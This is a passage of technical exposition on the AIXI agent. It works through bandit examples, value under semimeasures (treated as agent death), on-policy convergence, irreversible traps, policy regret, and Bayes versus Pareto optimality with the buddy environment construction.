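With discounting, γₖrₖ replaces rₖ, and m can go to infinity. Without discounting, an infinite horizon can lead even an agent that knows its environment to earn no reward. Hutter imagines a worker who may take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. Each day of work earns a reward of 0 and each day of holiday earns 1. A worker with 110 days to live should work for 10 and rest for 100, and one with 10,100 days should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. A worker who never dies can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more, so he never stops working and his total reward is zero. In the 2003 article, Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the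 model and thought that the choice of universal machine had only a slight effect.

The calculation is enormous. With two actions and two percepts, a plan ten steps deep has 4^10 branches, about a million. Hutter had in mind an agent with a camera and a screen, a lifetime of about 2^32 steps, and some 2^65536 possible combinations of action and percept at each step. Such an agent can't try every action or wait for a situation to repeat, so it has to generalise by relying on the programs that have fitted the history so far.

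### A decision by hand

A new box has two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives either 1 or 0 at random, with 1 coming up on 90 per cent of presses in the good environment and 10 per cent in the bad one. The lamp stays dark, so the percept is just the reward. The agent gives the good environment a prior weight of 0.4 and the bad one 0.6. It has two presses left, and their rewards count equally.

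If the agent looks only one step ahead, it should press left, because the expected reward for pressing right is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, less than the 0.5 for pressing left. Both environments give the 0.5 with certainty, so the agent learns nothing from pressing left and the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6. Left is therefore the better choice on the second press too, and the total reward is 1.

Now suppose it presses right first. With probability 0.42, the button pays 1. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of the good environment to 0.36/0.42 = 6/7, and another press of the right button has an expected payment of 6/7 × 0.9 + 1/7 × 0.1, or about 0.79. So the agent presses right again. With probability 0.58, the button pays nothing. The weight of the good environment falls to 0.04/0.58, about 0.07, and the agent goes back to the left button for 0.5. The expected total is

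0.42 + 0.42 × 0.79 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 1.04.

AIXI's planning rule therefore chooses right. This lowers the expected reward of the first press by 0.08, from 0.5 to 0.42, but raises that of the second press from 0.5 to 0.62, because the agent can use what it has seen. The rule contains no bonus for curiosity, so information has value only if it improves later choices.

No fixed sequence of two presses does as well. Pressing left twice gives 1, pressing each button once gives 0.92 in either order, and pressing right twice gives 0.84. The extra 0.04 comes from choosing the second press based on the first payment, so the second maximum has to follow the first sum in the formula.

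How much AIXI explores depends on the prior and the horizon. With two presses remaining, pressing right first is better whenever the weight of the good environment exceeds 11/30, about 0.37. If the weight is 0.3, pressing right first brings an expected total of only 0.92, compared with 1 for pressing left, so the agent presses left. Left reveals nothing, so the weight stays at 0.3. With three presses remaining, the same agent presses right first, for an expected total of 1.514 compared with 1.5, because it can use the information on two later presses.

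Hutter shows that a forecaster that knows the true source of a sequence, and earns a reward for each correct guess, loses nothing by considering only the next reward.

The box is a small bandit problem, in which the next reward depends only on the latest action. Bayesian statisticians have long solved such problems by putting a prior on the unknown chances and maximizing the expected total reward. AIXI applies the same method to every lower semicomputable environment at once. Some later agents have extra rules that make them explore more than they would by maximizing expected total reward alone.

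### Values in the mixture and in the environments

The value of a fixed policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the environments, weighted by the posterior:

V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) V(π, ν, h).

Running π in ξ gives every history the same probability as drawing an environment at random according to the weights and then running π in it. The expected reward is therefore the same in both cases, so the value of π in ξ is linear in the weights.

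The box example confirms this. AIXI's plan was to press right, then press right again only if the first press paid. Its expected reward is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.76 in the good environment and 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.56 in the bad one. The weighted average is 0.4 × 1.76 + 0.6 × 0.56 = 1.04, the same as before.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as maximizing expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Because this average is linear in the weights, maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing value in the mixture ξ. The maximization can give up reward in some environments to achieve a higher average. AIXI's plan earns 1.76 in the good environment, where the best possible plan earns 1.8, and 0.56 in the bad environment, where pressing left twice would earn 1.

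The optimal value obeys only an inequality:

V\*(ξ, h) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) V\*(ν, h).

In each environment, no policy earns more than the best policy for that environment, so a policy's weighted average value can't exceed the weighted average of the optimal values. This holds even for the policy that is best in ξ. In the example, the optimal values are 1.8 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.32. An agent that learned which box it had before its first press would have an expected reward of 1.32. AIXI's expected reward is 1.04, which is 0.28 lower because AIXI starts without knowing which box it has.

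The inequality is easier to see on a graph of value against w, the weight of the good environment, when one press remains. The value of pressing left is a flat line at 0.5, and the value of pressing right is a rising line, 0.1 + 0.8w. The optimal value is the higher of the two lines at each w, so it bends upwards where they cross, at w = 0.5. This shape is convex, which means that the average of the optimal values at two points is never below the optimal value at the average of those points.

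This explains why information can't lower the expected optimal value. Pressing right moves the weight from 0.4 to either 0.86 or 0.07, which average to 0.4 when weighted by their probabilities. The optimal values at those weights are 0.79 and 0.5. Their average, using the same probabilities, is 0.62, which is higher than the optimal value of 0.5 at the original weight. If both new weights had been below 0.5, the agent would have pressed left in either case, and the information would not have raised the expected value.

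### Programs that stop replying

Like Solomonoff's M, the mixture ξ is a semimeasure. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing percepts. These programs can't be removed from the list because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs keep producing them. The planner must handle the missing probability, and the two ways of writing the planning rule handle it differently.

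The recursion gives the recursive value, which weights each reward by the probability that the interaction lasts long enough to produce it. The written-out formula gives the iterative value, which weights the whole sum rₜ + … + rₘ by the probability that the interaction lasts until step m. The two values agree when no probability is missing. Suppose instead that one action gives reward 1 and then ends the interaction, while another gives 0.1 now and 0.1 at the next and last step. The recursive values are 1 and 0.2. The iterative values are 0 and 0.2, because the iterative value leaves out all rewards from histories that end early. Maximizing the two values therefore leads to different actions.

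Hutter treated the two forms as interchangeable in 2003, even for semimeasures, but Leike and Hutter later proved that they are not. Leike's thesis and most later papers define value using the recursive form. This is more sensible, because the agent should not lose a reward it has already collected when the interaction stops afterwards.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret an end to the percepts as the agent's death. A policy maps histories to actions, so without a next percept there can be no next action. They prove that every policy has the same recursive value as it would if the missing probability led to a state that gives zero reward at every step and that no action can leave. The proof needs only the fact that the added histories contribute rewards of zero.

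Because death always has a value of zero, subtracting 1 from every reward can change which action the agent prefers. Normally, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 1 and preserve their ranking. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.5 forever and the right button ends the interaction. With rewards between 0 and 1, left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 0. After the subtraction, left is worth −0.5 and right is still worth 0, so the agent presses right. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, such an agent chooses certain death whenever an action leading to it is available. They tentatively suggest that negative rewards might make a dangerously capable agent shut itself down, but add that a suicidal agent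 would itself be a safety risk.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they know of no strong argument that it does. A program that stops printing may be a predictor with no further predictions, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. On this reading, ξ describes a set of probability distributions, each of which distributes the missing probability differently among possible continuations. To get a single value from the set, they use the Choquet integral, a generalised expectation that here equals the expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

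If rewards are never negative and zero is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever. The pessimistic value then equals the recursive value, and both readings recommend the same actions. The readings can differ when zero is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a perilous one gives 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise yields no percept, then or later. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3 if missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, and the possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives 1 at every step and the value is 4/3. Solomonoff instead rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which would make the perilous action always give 2, for a value of 2.

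For AIXI in its usual form, with rewards from 0 to 1, including 0, the choice between death and pessimistic ignorance makes no practical difference. This equivalence depends on the pessimism, though, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify it.

Death also distorts what a Bayesian agent can learn. Suppose one environment ends the interaction with probability 0.1 at every step, and another is identical except that it never does. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the deadly environment against the safe one by 0.9. After 44 steps the odds are less than a hundredth of their starting value, even if the deadly environment is the true one. Only the agent's own death would count in favour of the deadly environment, and the agent can't observe it. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying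 at the next step tends to zero along the history it lives through, whatever the real danger.

The estimate need not fall for actions that AIXI never takes. In their example, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. Because AIXI never jumps, an environment in which jumping is harmless would produce exactly the same percepts as the true one, so the odds between the two never change. AIXI becomes certain that it will go on living, but it can still believe, correctly in this case, that jumping would kill it.

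## Why accurate prediction does not secure good action

AIXI joins a predictor that has strong guarantees to a planning rule that is optimal whenever the agent knows its environment. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, thought it plausible that a union of two optimal theories is itself optimal. Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The mixture ξ dominates the true environment μ.
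2. So the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities.
3. So its estimates of value converge to the true values.
4. So the actions that look best to the agent become the actions that are best.

Dominance makes the agent's value estimates converge, but only for the policy the agent follows. To choose well, the agent must compare that policy with others, and its estimates for those may stay wrong forever.

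### Value estimates for the policy the agent follows

Fix a policy π and write μ^π(h) for the probability of the history h when π acts in μ, and ξ^π(h) for its probability when π acts in ξ. The policy contributes the same factor to both, so dominance carries over from percepts to whole histories:

ξ^π(h) ≥ w(μ) μ^π(h).

A history is a sequence of symbols, so the results about sequences apply to it. The mixture's expected total log loss on the percepts exceeds that of a predictor that knows μ by at most ln(1/w(μ)), whatever the policy. The theorem on merging of opinions also implies that, with probability 1, ξ^π and μ^π come to agree on every event in the agent's future.

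It remains to get from probabilities to values. A policy's value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, the scaled sum of discounted rewards. Such an expectation equals the average, over all thresholds u from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds u. "The sum exceeds 0.7" is an event like any other. So if ξ^π and μ^π differ by at most d on every event, the two values also differ by at most d. Merging makes d shrink to zero, and therefore

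V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

with probability 1 along the histories that π produces in μ. This is on-policy convergence. Leike proves it in this form, while Hutter's 2005 book had a weaker version in which only the expected difference goes to zero. The probability missing from ξ causes no difficulty if the end of the interaction counts as one more outcome, with no reward after it. The result covers AIXI too, because AIXI's policy is a fixed rule from histories to actions, even though its beliefs change along the way.

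An agent with a bounded effective horizon does not need full merging to estimate the value of its own policy accurately. At γ = 0.9, correct probabilities for the next 44 steps are enough to estimate that value to within 0.01. If the horizon grows with the agent's age, its forecasts must be correct further and further ahead.

On-policy convergence holds for every policy, including one that takes the worst available action at every step. An agent that keeps pressing a button that gives no reward will soon correctly predict that it will receive none. An agent's accurate predictions of its own rewards are therefore not evidence that it chooses well.

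Consider what AIXI would need. It follows a policy π that looks at least as good as any alternative σ:

V(π, ξ, h) ≥ V(σ, ξ, h).

For π to be near-optimal, roughly the same inequality has to hold with μ in place of ξ. On-policy convergence lets us replace ξ with μ on the left side, but doing so on the right would require a correct estimate of σ's value on histories that π produced. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write that AIXI learns the value of its own actions but in general not the value of actions it could have taken and did not. They add that too little exploration preserves the bias of the prior indefinitely.

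Only underestimates of a policy's value can do lasting harm. If AIXI overrates a policy σ so much that σ looks best, it follows σ, and its experience corrects the estimate. In the long run, the value AIXI expects from its own policy matches what that policy earns, which cannot exceed the best value achievable in μ. So AIXI does not keep expecting more than that best value, but it can keep expecting less, because it has no reason to follow a policy that it underrates.

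Dominance means that for every sequence of actions, including counterfactual ones, ξ assigns the resulting percepts at least w(μ) times their true probability. But dominance corrects errors only by limiting the total log loss, and an error about an action the agent never takes adds nothing to that loss.

### An untried button

The left button of a new box always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has never pressed the right button and considers two environments possible: one with prior weight q, in which the right button always gives a reward of 1, and another in which it always gives 0. Discounting is geometric with factor γ, so the present step carries a share 1 − γ of the remaining discount weight.

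Never pressing right has value 0.5. A single press of the right button settles the question. If it pays 1, the agent keeps pressing it, for a value of 1. If it pays 0, the agent has wasted a step and goes back to the left button, for a value of γ/2. Trying the right button is therefore worth

q + (1 − q)γ/2,

which is more than 1/2 exactly when

q > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091, and at γ = 0.99 it is just under 0.01. A more patient agent accepts a lower chance of success, but the threshold is above zero for every γ below 1.

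Now let q = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. Trying the right button is worth 0.4775, less than the 0.5 from pressing left, so the agent presses left. That reward gives it no new information, and under geometric discounting its next decision is the same as this one, so it presses left forever.

Suppose that the right button would have given a reward of 1. The agent assigns probability 1 to every percept it receives, so its total log loss is zero, below the bound of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Its estimate of its own value, 0.5, is exact from the start. Yet the best policy has value 1, so the agent falls short by 0.5 at every step, forever. It also continues to expect an average reward of 0.05 from the right button, which would always give 1.

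The agent has made no mistake by the standard of its prior. If it stays with the left button, it forgoes 0.5 in value if the right one is good, which has prior probability 0.05, so the expected loss is 0.025. If it tries the right button, it loses 0.05 in value if that button is a dud, which has prior probability 0.95, so the expected loss is 0.0475. Over many such boxes, with good right buttons in one out of twenty, an agent that always tried the right button would earn less than one that never did.

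Economists call this outcome incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and can choose among finitely many prices. He showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy for discounted profit is not, in general, certain to learn the true demand eventually. The seller observes demand only at the price it charges. To learn about another price, it has to charge that price for a while, and the expected gain may not cover the expected loss. Later economic work, which allowed much broader sets of choices, found that under general conditions the decision maker's beliefs converge, but may not converge to the truth, and that in some problems it is optimal to let this happen. Leike notes that the posterior weights in a Bayesian mixture also converge with probability 1. In the box, the weight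 of the true environment converges only in the sense that it stays at 0.05.

In this box, an agent that becomes more patient with age would escape. If the reward at step k has weight 1/k², an agent with q = 0.05 puts off the experiment while early rewards still matter a great deal, then presses the right button at step 37.

This remedy fails in general, as Laurent Orseau proved in a theorem that Leike presents. In any class that contains all computable environments, for every Bayes-optimal policy there is some environment where, from some step on, the policy's value is 1/2 below the best attainable. The proof starts with an environment in which one button always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other leads into a corridor. The corridor gives no reward for nearly a whole effective horizon and then returns the agent to the start. It is longer for an agent with a longer horizon, so even a patient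 agent loses a lot of reward by entering it.

Suppose the agent entered this corridor infinitely often. Each time, its true value at the entrance would be close to zero, so by on-policy convergence its estimate would also approach zero. But this environment is deterministic and always consistent with the agent's history, so the environment's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. Pressing the safe button forever in this environment would earn 1/2. The best value in the mixture is therefore always at least w/2, which contradicts an estimate close to zero. So the agent enters the corridor only finitely often.

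We can now change the environment so that, at some point after the agent's last visit, the corridor button starts giving a reward of 1 on every press. The changed environment is also computable and gives the agent the same history, so the agent never goes back. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent stops exploring because it correctly predicts how much reward it would lose by exploring, so on-policy convergence is a premise of the proof.

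### One irreversible choice

With the untried button, the agent could have improved its position at any moment, but in a trap it cannot. Leike uses an environment in which the first action permanently sets the reward to 1 if the agent presses left and 0 if it presses right. A second environment reverses these outcomes.

Suppose the prior weights are 0.6 and 0.4. In the mixture, pressing left first has a value of 0.6 and pressing right first has a value of 0.4, so the agent presses left. If the second environment is the true one, the agent never receives any reward, although pressing right would have given it a value of 1.

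The agent learns from the first reward which environment is the true one, and after that it predicts every percept correctly, including those that would follow actions it doesn't take. Its total log loss is ln(1/0.4), about 0.92 nats, all of it on the first percept. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best value still attainable from the history it has reached. By that standard the agent is optimal from the second step on, because every policy is worth zero from then on.

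A more intelligent agent could not have solved the problem. A policy that presses left first with probability p has value p in one environment and 1 − p in the other. These values add up to 1, so every policy gets at most half of the possible value in at least one of the environments. A forecaster with two equally weighted sources has no such conflict. Whichever source is the true one, the forecaster's total excess log loss over the infinite future is at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

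AIXI's class always contains an environment that ruins it. Following Leike's construction, let a be AIXI's first action, assuming that it breaks ties by a fixed rule. In one computable environment, taking a first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and taking any other action first leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI's value there is 0, although the best possible value is 1. No program can produce a sequence that defeats the predictor, but a program can implement an environment that ruins AIXI because it only needs to encode one of AIXI's actions.

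### What Bayes optimality guarantees in the true environment

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value over the class. An elementary derivation shows how much this implies about its value in μ alone. Let π be Bayes-optimal and let σ be an optimal policy for μ. Since no policy has a higher average than π,

Σ w(ν) V(π, ν) ≥ Σ w(ν) V(σ, ν).

Put the two terms for μ on one side and the rest on the other:

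w(μ) [V(σ, μ) − V(π, μ)] ≤ Σ w(ν) [V(π, ν) − V(σ, ν)],

where the sum on the right now runs over every environment except μ. Each difference in that sum is at most 1, because values lie between 0 and 1, and the weights in it add up to at most 1 − w(μ). Dividing by w(μ) gives

V\*(μ) − V(π, μ) ≤ (1 − w(μ))/w(μ).

The left-hand side is the agent's shortfall in μ. If the agent assigns μ a prior weight of 0.9, the shortfall is at most 0.11. If the weight is 1/2, the bound is 1, which is the largest shortfall possible. The bound is therefore informative only if the agent initially assigns the true environment more weight than all the others combined.

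| Prior weight of μ | Upper bound on excess log loss, whole future | Upper bound on shortfall in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 nats | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 nats | 19 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 nats | 1,048,575 |

At a weight of 2^(−20), the predictor's excess loss over a million steps averages at most 0.000014 nats per step. For the agent, the same weight gives an upper limit of about a million on a quantity that never exceeds 1, so the limit is uninformative.

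Bayes optimality alone implies nothing stronger, so a better derivation would not help. For weights below 1/2, the irreversible choice already produces a shortfall of 1. For a weight w above 1/2, we change the rewards so that pressing left first gives (1 − w)/w for ever in μ and nothing in the other environment, while pressing right first gives nothing in μ and 1 for ever in the other. Both choices have an average value of 1 − w, so pressing right is Bayes-optimal, and its shortfall in μ is exactly (1 − w)/w.

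The two columns of the table differ greatly, although both derive from dominance or something close to it. Dominance has a direct counterpart for values. Because the value in ξ is a weighted average with no negative terms, V(π, ξ) ≥ w(μ)V(π, μ) for every policy π. For log loss, taking logarithms turns the factor w(μ) into an additive constant, which becomes negligible beside a total that can grow without limit. Value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying it by a weight such as 2^(−20) leaves almost nothing. The inequality also concerns value in the mixture, which may come entirely from reward in environments other than μ.

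The same derivation works after any history if posterior weights replace prior ones. Once the posterior weight of μ reaches 0.99, the shortfall from then on is at most about 0.01. After the irreversible choice, this weight rises to 1 and the bound falls to 0, which is correct because there is nothing left to gain. In the untried-button example, the weight stays at 0.05, so the bound stays at 19. Leike uses a similar inequality, in which each environment's shortfall is multiplied by its posterior weight, as the starting point for proving a convergence theorem for action under a further assumption.

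Hutter expected the bounds on AIXI's value to be weaker than the loss bounds for prediction because AIXI's class of problems is much larger. The size of the class can't be the whole explanation, since a class of just two environments can make near-optimal action in both impossible, while the predictor does well even on an infinite class.

### One sequence for all forecasters, a separate history for each policy

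A green flash of the lamp shows how well every forecaster in the class predicted it, including Bea, even if the mixture gave her forecasts hardly any weight. If Bea turns out to be right, the mixture can switch to her forecasts at flash 1,000 and do as well from then on as if it had used them from the start.

Unlike predictors, policies can't all be scored on the same experience, and an agent can't always switch between them without consequence. An agent that presses the left button sees the reward for left but may learn nothing about the reward for right. If it adopts a new policy at step 1,000, that policy has to start from the state the old one led to. After an irreversible choice, the agent may be unable to reach a better outcome even if it knows how every policy would have scored.

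The same difference arises in online learning, where a player chooses an action in each round and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 set by an adversary. The usual measure of performance is regret, the player's total loss minus that of the best single action over the same rounds. This comparison makes sense for bets on the weather, because the bets don't affect the weather. If the adversary reacts to the player, however, regret refers to a situation that could never arise, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). It scores the single action on losses the adversary set in response to the player's actual past actions, even though repeating the single action would have changed that past.

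A player can even exploit the definition of regret. Suppose a certain action always makes the adversary impose the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player does then. A player who keeps repeating that action suffers the maximum loss in nearly every round but still has low regret, because every alternative action in those rounds has the same loss.

Arora and colleagues therefore propose policy regret, which subtracts the loss that the player would have suffered by taking the single action from the first round on, with the adversary reacting to those actions. They prove that no player can guarantee a policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In their proof, the player's first action irreversibly determines the losses in all later rounds. At least one action has a positive probability p of being the player's first. The adversary assigns a loss of 0 in the first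 round. In every later round it assigns a loss of 1 if the player opened with that action, and 0 otherwise. After 1,000 rounds the player's expected loss is 999p, while repeating any other action from the start would have led to a loss of 0. The ordinary regret is still zero, because from the second round on all actions carry the same loss.

High regret in the ordinary sense need not mean bad play either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a player whose last two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If the last two actions differed, the player earns 0. Every reward of 1 is followed by a reward of 0, so no strategy averages more than 1/2 in the long run. Always repeating the same action achieves that average, but its ordinary regret is 1/2 per round, because in any single round the other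 action would have earned 1.

The 2018 paper concludes from this game that low regret of either kind implies high regret of the other. With these exact rewards, repeating the pattern A, A, B, B forever is an exception, since it also averages 1/2 and has no regret of either kind. Raising the reward for repetition to 0.6 removes the exception, so the conclusion still holds.

Low policy regret becomes possible when the adversary has a short memory. Suppose each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The method in the 2012 paper plays every action for a block of τ rounds and reports only the block's average loss to an ordinary learning algorithm. After the first m rounds of a block, the losses are the same as if the player had never done anything else, so the average is nearly a fair test of the action together with its consequences. If the ordinary algorithm has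 a regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret after T rounds is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

With R(J) = √J, a memory of one action, a million rounds and blocks of 100, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. This is about twenty times the ordinary regret bound of 1,000, but it still vanishes as a share of the rounds.

An environment whose memory is limited to the last m rounds cannot contain traps, because a mistake has no effect after m rounds. The environments in AIXI's class have no such limit, and the agent's first action may affect their percepts forever.

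## Bayes optimality, Pareto optimality and the Legg–Hutter measure

No policy can be near-optimal in every environment of a class that contains irreversible choices, so a claim that AIXI is optimal has to mean something weaker. Given two policies, each will usually do better than the other in some environment. Bayes optimality compares policies by their average value over the class. Pareto optimality compares them in each environment and rules out a policy only if another is never worse and sometimes better. AIXI is optimal in both senses, but it is Bayes optimal by definition, and every other policy is Pareto optimal too.

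### Three names for one average

A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes value in the mixture ξ after every history. Bayes optimality at the start requires this only before the first action. With V(π, ν) for the value of π in ν from the first step on, the condition is

V(π, ξ) ≥ V(σ, ξ) for every policy σ.

The two conditions differ only at histories the agent will never reach. If the agent chose badly after a history it might reach, with some discount weight still to come, correcting that choice would raise its value at the start. But a policy under which the agent always presses left can be Bayes-optimal at the start whatever it prescribes after a press of right.

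In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter write their measure as

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments and w is a universal prior. (The 2007 version covers only computable environments that never stop, and has no explicit discounting.) Value is linear in the weights, so the right-hand side is simply V(π, ξ). A policy with the highest possible intelligence score is therefore a policy that is Bayes-optimal at the start.

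Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives the same property a third name, balanced Pareto optimality. If an agent switches from policy π to policy σ, its loss in value in environment ν is Δ(ν) = V(π, ν) − V(σ, ν), which is negative where σ does better. The policy π is balanced Pareto optimal if the weighted sum of these losses, Σ w(ν)Δ(ν), is at least zero for every σ. That sum equals V(π, ξ) − V(σ, ξ), so the condition is again that V(π, ξ) ≥ V(σ, ξ) for every σ, which is Bayes optimality.

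AIXI is Bayes optimal, Pareto optimal and maximal on the Legg–Hutter measure because it is defined as the agent that maximizes value in ξ. These results do not depend on dominance or on any theorem about learning.

The Legg–Hutter score lies between 0 and 1, but no policy reaches either end, because the class contains a heaven environment that always gives a reward of 1 and a hell environment that always gives 0. If each has weight 2^(−10), every policy scores between about 0.001 and 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that computable policies come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, although AIXI itself is incomputable. For example, at γ = 0.9, a policy can store a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history of the first 44 steps and take the same action at every step after that. This policy scores within 0.01 of AIXI, because the later steps carry less than 1 per cent of the discount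 weight. Such a table exists, although nobody could fill it in without first computing AIXI's actions. An agent that stops responding to its percepts after 44 steps can therefore be nearly as intelligent by this measure as any agent can be.

### Comparing policies environment by environment

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy is at least as good in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Unlike the average, this comparison does not use the weights.

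The earlier box with two presses remaining shows the difference. Its left button always pays 0.5, and its right button pays 1 on 90 per cent of presses in the good environment (weight 0.4) and on 10 per cent in the bad one. These are the expected total rewards of every deterministic plan:

| Plan | Good environment | Bad environment | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right again only if it paid (AIXI's plan) | 1.76 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
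| Left twice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each button once, in either order | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Right twice | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Right, then right again only if it did not pay | 1.44 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

The plan in the last row is not Pareto optimal, since AIXI's plan earns more in both environments. Pressing each button once is not Pareto optimal either, because a randomized plan does better in both. An agent that follows AIXI's plan with probability 0.6 and otherwise presses left twice expects 1.456 in the good environment and 0.736 in the bad one, compared with 1.4 and 0.6 for pressing each button once. The other three plans are Pareto optimal, and the criterion does not rank them.

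Any Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal, provided every environment has positive weight. Hutter proves this by contradiction. Suppose π is Bayes-optimal and σ is at least as good everywhere and strictly better in one environment. Multiply each environment's value by its weight and add:

Σ w(ν) V(σ, ν) > Σ w(ν) V(π, ν).

The inequality is strict because the environment where σ does better has positive weight. But then σ has a higher value in ξ than π, which is impossible because π has the highest value in ξ.

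The proof depends on the weights being positive. Suppose both buttons always give a reward of 0.5 in one environment, while in another the left button always gives 0.5 and the right gives 1. An agent that assigns zero weight to the second environment can be Bayes-optimal while always pressing left, even though pressing right is equally good in the first environment and better in the second.

In the box, every Pareto-optimal plan is also Bayes-optimal under some prior. Pressing left twice is best when the prior weight of the good environment is below 11/30, pressing right twice is best when it is above 0.9, and AIXI's plan is best in between. So Pareto optimality does not determine which prior the agent should use.

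Balanced Pareto optimality says more, because it limits the trades a rival can offer. If an agent gives up AIXI's plan and presses left twice, it gains 0.44 in the bad environment and loses 0.76 in the good one. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, that is a gain of 0.264 against a loss of 0.304. In general, if σ does worse than the Bayes-optimal policy in only one environment λ, its gain in any other environment η is at most

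(w(λ)/w(η)) × the loss in λ.

With universal weights, this limit is weak when η is much more complex than λ. If λ has a 10-bit program and η a 30-bit program, the ratio of their weights is 2^20, or about a million. A rival policy that loses one millionth of value in λ may then gain the full 1 in η. If η is the true environment, the guarantee therefore allows AIXI to earn 0 while a policy that is almost as good on average earns 1.

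### The buddy environment

In 2009 Hutter listed Pareto optimality among the important results supporting the claim that AIXI is universally optimal, although his earlier papers had called it only a necessary condition. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class containing all lower semicomputable environments.

Take any policy π, and suppose some σ is at least as good in every environment and strictly better in one. Since their values differ somewhere, the two policies must part ways at some point that matters. There is a history h that both can produce, after which they choose different actions while some discount weight remains. Let k be the step at which they part. Leike and Hutter now build what they call a buddy environment for π:

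1. Up to step k − 1, it produces the percepts recorded in h.
2. If the action at step k is the one π takes after h, it gives a reward of 1 at that step and for ever after.
3. If the action at step k is any other, it gives a reward of 0 at that step and for ever after.

Both policies pass through h and collect the same rewards on the way. From step k on, π receives 1 at every step and σ receives 0. The value of π is therefore higher than that of σ by Γₖ/Γ₁, the share of the discount weight that remains at step k. This contradicts the assumption that σ is at least as good as π everywhere.

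The buddy environment belongs to the class because a program for it needs to store only one finite history and one action. The program does not need to compute π, so the theorem also covers incomputable policies. The environment needs only finitely many internal states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes. Leike and Hutter state the theorem for deterministic policies, but the same idea works for randomised ones if the environment rewards an action that π takes with higher probability than σ does.

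The worst plan in the table presses right, then presses right again only if the first press did not pay. AIXI's plan also starts with right, but it presses right again if the first press pays 1. We can add an environment to the class in which the first press pays 1 and the second pays 1 for left and 0 for right. There the worst plan earns 2 and AIXI's plan earns 1. AIXI's plan did better in both of the original environments, but it no longer does better in every environment in the class.

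The buddy environment may have a tiny prior weight, and the two policies may first differ so late that the difference in value is negligible. Neither fact matters for Pareto optimality, because any difference in any environment counts. For the same reason, the criterion can rule out some policies in a class of two environments but none in the universal class. Each added environment is another in which a policy must do no worse than its rival to be superior. Enlarging the class makes it easier to believe that it contains the true environment, but also makes Pareto optimality easier to achieve. In the universal class, even an agent that presses the same button forever is Pareto optimal, as AIXI is.

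### Pareto-optimal predictors

The mixture is also Pareto optimal as a predictor. Hutter proves this for the squared error of the forecasts, for relative entropy, for the number of errors, and for the loss of someone who bases decisions on the forecasts. For errors and decision losses, the proof is the averaging argument given above. For squared error, it relies on the mixture's forecast being a weighted mean, which minimizes the weighted average squared distance from the numbers it averages. The mixture is not Pareto optimal for some other measures, including the sum of absolute differences in probability.

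Here too, Pareto optimality alone proves little. A forecaster who gives green a probability of 0.5 at every flash has the lowest possible expected log loss if the lamp behaves like a fair coin, and any different forecasts do strictly worse on that lamp. This forecaster is therefore Pareto optimal for log loss in every class that contains the fair coin. Yet if the lamp is always green, its loss reaches 693 nats over the first thousand flashes and keeps growing. A mixture that gives "always green" a weight of 2^(−20) loses at most 13.9 nats in total, by the dominance bound. The mixture is a better predictor because of this bound, and AIXI's values have no comparable bound.

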